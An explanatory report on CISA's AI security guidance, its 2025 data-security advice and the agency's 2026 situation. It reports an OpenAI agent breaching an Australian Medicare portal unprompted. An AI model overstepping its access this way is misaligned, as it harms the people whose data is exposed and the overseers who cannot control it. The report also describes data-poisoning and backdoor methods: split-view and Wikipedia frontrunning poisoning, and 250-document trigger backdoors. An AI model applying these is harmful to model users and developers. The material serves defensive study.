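The exclusion works less well for AI agents, which can break into a system without any attacker telling them to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

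This breach doesn't fit the playbook's definition of an incident well. The definition covers harm to an AI system, to systems that it enables or creates, and to the information on them, but here the AI system was the intruder. Unless the portal itself depended on AI, the breach was an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Australia, and for OpenAI it was a model misbehaving, which sounds like an AI safety issue, and the playbook doesn't cover AI safety. An OpenAI employee who read the playbook literally could have concluded that it didn't apply.

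One could stretch the definition by treating the agent's access to the portal as part of the AI system, but it would be simpler to add unauthorised actions *by* an AI system. The 2015 law probably needs less change on this point, because it defines a threat by what an action may do to a computer system, and an agent's break-in could qualify. But it doesn't protect a company that informs a foreign government directly.

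The playbook could still have helped. OpenAI took part in the first exercise, and Australia's cyber agency was a partner on the playbook. If OpenAI had reported the breach to CISA in June, CISA could have warned Australia within days. The contacts Romans described were meant for this kind of report. But reporting is voluntary, so even a perfect definition would not have obliged OpenAI to report the breach.

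### The promised updates

A revised edition could fix the definition. When the playbook came out, CISA called it a "living document" and Easterly said CISA would update it regularly. Nearly two years later, CISA does not appear to have published a new edition.

Easterly left office with the Biden administration six days after the playbook's release, and Einstein resigned the next month. In July 2025 a support contract expired, and the number of the firm's contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. By September 2026, CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people and setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry, Geller reported. Until CISA revises the playbook, companies that want to report a rogue agent have a checklist designed for attacks like the one on MathGPT.

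## February 2025 to December 2026: Einstein's resignation, the AI data security guidance and CISA's place since

Einstein resigned in February 2025, six months after her promotion, while the Trump administration was cutting staff across the government. A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that she left "of her own volition" (*CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month*, 2025). She was still a probationary employee, which made her easier to dismiss. She had turned down deferred resignation, which paid federal employees for some months if they agreed to leave.

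CISA was about to hire roughly five people for Einstein's AI team, but the layoffs and a federal hiring freeze prevented it. When Nextgov/FCW asked about the AI office, a CISA spokesperson replied that "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" were working on the issue. The press seems to have reported little about Einstein's work since then.

The NSA (2025) announced *AI Data Security*, which its AI Security Center produced with five partner agencies, on May 22, 2025. No source appears to show that Einstein worked on it before she left CISA. *AI Data Security* cites an executive order that Trump signed in late January 2025, so the agencies wrote or revised at least part of it during her last weeks there or after she left.

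### Protecting data at six stages

"Deploying AI Systems Securely" mostly deals with a finished model and the servers it runs on. The 2025 guidance also covers the data that goes into a model during training and daily use. Its readership is wider too. It names federal civilian agencies and critical infrastructure operators, which CISA looks after, alongside defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. The NSA's press release highlights only the defence readers.

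The agencies follow a six-stage life cycle that NIST had already defined for AI systems, and they match each stage with protections and risks.

| Stage | Examples of data protection | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Threat modelling, privacy measures from the start | Data supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Encryption, access controls, collecting no more than necessary | Supply chain, malicious changes |
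| Build and use the model | Guarding training data against tampering, checking its quality | Supply chain, malicious changes |
| Verify and validate | Adversarial testing, checking that the data is intact | Supply chain, malicious changes |
| Deploy and use | Zero trust, secure APIs, watching for odd behaviour | Supply chain, malicious changes, drift |
| Operate and monitor | Repeated risk assessments, secure deletion, plans for incidents | Supply chain, malicious changes, drift |

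The agencies want organisations to repeat testing whenever new data or user feedback goes into the model. If a company retrains its chatbot on answers that customers marked as helpful, for example, those marks become training data, and a group of hostile customers could use them to steer the model.

The document then lists ten practices. Suppose the water utility from the earlier example decides to train its own pump model on ten years of sensor records. The practices that matter most against tampering would work like this:

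- **Provenance records.** The utility logs where each batch of records came from and every change to it. The log is append-only, so staff can add entries but nobody can quietly rewrite old ones.
- **Hashes.** It computes a hash of each file and checks it again after every transfer and before training.
- **Digital signatures.** Anyone who corrects a record signs the new version, so the utility can tell who changed it. The agencies recommend signature methods that a future quantum computer could not forge.
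- **Encryption.** The utility encrypts the records in storage, in transit and, where it can, during processing.
- **Access control.** It sorts data by sensitivity and limits who can open each class. The model's output generally gets the same classification as its input, so a summary of confidential reports is confidential as well.

The other practices cover trusted computing environments, certified storage devices, privacy techniques such as replacing real names with invented ones, secure erasure of old drives, and regular risk assessments. Most of this is ordinary data security. The document offers more that is new on the three risks.

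### Poisoned web datasets

The data supply chain is everyone who handles data before it reaches the model. Its weak points are easiest to see in the huge datasets that developers gather from the web.

For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, many publishers release image datasets as lists of web links with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites. Suppose one link leads to a photo of a stop sign on a hobbyist's website. If the hobbyist lets the domain name expire, a stranger can buy it and put any picture at that address. The next developer to download the dataset gets the stranger's picture with the caption "stop sign", even though the publisher's list hasn't changed. This is called split-view poisoning because the publisher and the developer see different things at the same link.

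A hash check catches the swap if the publisher's list includes a hash of the original photo. The developer's software then throws away any picture that doesn't match.

The NSA and its partners write that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for roughly $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) arrived at both figures in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by looking up which domains in popular datasets had expired and what they cost. An attacker could control at least 0.1% of COYO-700M, or about 750,000 images, for $1,000, and 0.01% of it for $60 a year.

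Shares this small are enough for an attack to work. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of a dataset of 400 million and trained a model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model mislabelled the image they had chosen as a target. They also bought some of the expired domains and, in six months, recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. So the agencies' price estimates are fair, at least at 2023 prices. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none.

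The agencies don't mention that the hash check also rejects harmless images. Any change to a picture alters its hash, and websites change pictures for innocent reasons such as resizing. When Carlini and colleagues went back to a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who discarded every mismatch, as the agencies advise, would lose 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The check also works only if people run it, and most of the popular download scripts for two older face datasets ignored the hashes that came with them.

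The agencies' other number, that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", is less solid. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and developers train on the snapshots. In an attack called frontrunning poisoning, someone who knows when the software will copy a given article vandalises it a few minutes earlier. Editors may well undo the damage within the hour, but the vandalised version stays in the snapshot.

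Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing any articles, that about 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits, or one in fifteen, would survive into the snapshot. They based this on how precisely they could predict when each article would be copied and how long editors take to reverse bad edits. An attacker would have to vandalise every article to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, and the researchers say that account blocks and editing limits would probably prevent an attack on that scale. The risk is still worrying if an attacker needs to corrupt only a few articles. The remedies are to copy articles in random order or to hold back the snapshot until editors have had time to review recent changes.

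Neither defence works for data that a developer crawls from the open web, because there is no original version to hash and no editor to catch vandalism. For such data, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many separate sites. They advise organisations that can't vet the data not to use it for now.

Most of their readers, though, adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has already trained, usually on a great deal of web text. The agencies tell these readers to ask the developer to certify that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer could truthfully certify this without ever having checked. The agencies admit that filtering web data is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they can't yet prescribe exact methods, so they also want developers to show test results for their filters.

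### Can clean data outnumber poison?

For maliciously modified data, the document recommends anomaly detection, cleaning the data before each round of training, and combining several models so that the others can outvote a poisoned one. The agencies also say that if the poisoned examples are few, a developer can add more clean data to "outnumber" them, so that the model "forgets" them, but this suggestion has not held up well.

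Five months later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever it was given the phrase.

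The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made hardly any difference.

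A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the link the model has learned between the phrase and gibberish. The agencies gave their advice under the heading of inaccurate information, where it makes more sense. If ten web pages give the wrong boiling point for a chemical and ten thousand give the right one, the model will probably learn the right one.

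When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. Mixing more clean text in with the poisoned documents did very little. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the full safety training that companies give a model before release. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated backdoors may need more documents.

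Still, a developer should not rely on a dataset's size for protection. A bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents. The agencies' advice on provenance and filtering is much sounder, since it aims to keep poisoned documents out.

### Drift or attack?

The third risk, data drift, can occur without an attacker, and the agencies call the resulting loss of accuracy "natural and expected". They recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing new data statistically with the training data, and retraining regularly. A hospital should monitor continuously to catch drift before it harms a patient.

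The 2024 guidance treated drift as a possible sign of compromise but gave no way to tell the two apart. In 2025 the agencies offered a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

The rule doesn't fit the guidance's own examples very well. The guidance lists two causes of drift that can happen overnight: a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data, and a company merger that changes who uses which files. If the water utility replaced a flow meter that reports in gallons with one that reports in litres, its readings would nearly quadruple from one day to the next, and staff following the rule would suspect an intruder.

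The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned behaved normally until someone used the trigger, so an operator watching for changes in accuracy would have seen no decline, gradual or sudden. A patient attacker could also alter data a little at a time. The agencies say only "more likely", and the rule is a reasonable way to decide which alarm to look at first. An operator could settle the flow meter case much faster with the provenance log, which would show that a technician had changed the meter that morning.

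### Later joint guidance

CISA and its partners continued to publish joint guidance, releasing principles for AI in operational technology in December 2025 and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on AI agents, in the spring of 2026. In the second paper, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and therefore to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, an instruction that TinyFish, an AI company, identified as the paper's lead directive. A company might, for example, let an agent draft refunds but hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it.

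Australia's cyber agency led that text, and the NSA (2026) announced on April 30 that it "joins" the Australians. CISA (2026) named itself first in its notice the next day. The trade press headline *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, from HSToday, also named CISA first and could easily mislead readers about who led the work.

A separate project, a centre where companies and agencies would share intelligence on AI security, has moved slowly since the White House ordered it in 2025. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

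### CISA without a chief AI officer

CISA had not replaced Einstein by May 2026, Axios reported, and does not appear to have done so since. Andersen, who became acting director, speaks for the agency on AI.

CISA has also lost more than a thousand people, including key experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In its budget for the following year, the administration proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs. One industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew who at CISA to share threat intelligence with. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise on policy as it once would have. A person familiar with Trump's thinking traced the hostility toward CISA to 2020, when its first director vouched for the security of the election that Trump lost.

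CISA is now reversing some of these staff losses. By late November 2026, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and CISA planned to hire at least 600 more, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*. Hiring all of them would replace most of the people who left, but not their experience or industry contacts.

CISA has also gone without a permanent director since Easterly left. Trump's earlier choice, Sean Plankey, withdrew. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* that the president nominated LoSapio, head of security at the software company Palantir, in November 2026, after nearly 22 months. Geller (2026) reported in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that LoSapio avoided questions on those subjects at his confirmation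 hearing. He also denied that the US Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021. Senators of both parties oppose him. A CISA spokesperson told Sabin that he has the technical expertise and experience for the job.

### The executive order and the task force

The administration's case that CISA still matters rests mainly on an executive order on AI security that Trump signed in mid-2026. It gives CISA a part in several tasks:

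- writing guidance on how federal agencies should defend their networks with AI;
- getting AI security tools to small operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities;
- helping the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities;
- designing, with the Treasury and the NSA, classified tests of advanced AI models.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen told a conference in June, "You can just Control-F and search our name". He said CISA would have "a foot" in every area of the government's work on AI security and promised binding directives to federal agencies on fixing vulnerabilities.

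The critics doubt that CISA has the people to do all this. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed to CISA's role in the classified tests and described the agency as "in tatters". Other agencies had received early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, but CISA had not. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in June White House officials were still considering whether to let CISA scan federal networks with it. The clearinghouse may even be a demotion. CISA had until then played the central role in warning about exploitable flaws, and under a draft of the order it would help the Treasury do so. But some experts told Axios they had doubts about how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts.

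In October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA had set up JCDC.AI to do much the same for AI security, but Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the new project. A month later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

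CISA may have a role behind the scenes that public accounts don't mention. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and since November has also been acting national cyber director. A former CISA official told Sabin that this arrangement could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton would hold the cyber post only until the Senate confirmed a successor, and that his jobs overlap anyway. A White House spokesperson described a "whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity.

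On November 12, the task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA already has a checklist for such reports, and the 2015 information-sharing law protects many of the companies that send them, as long as Congress keeps extending it.
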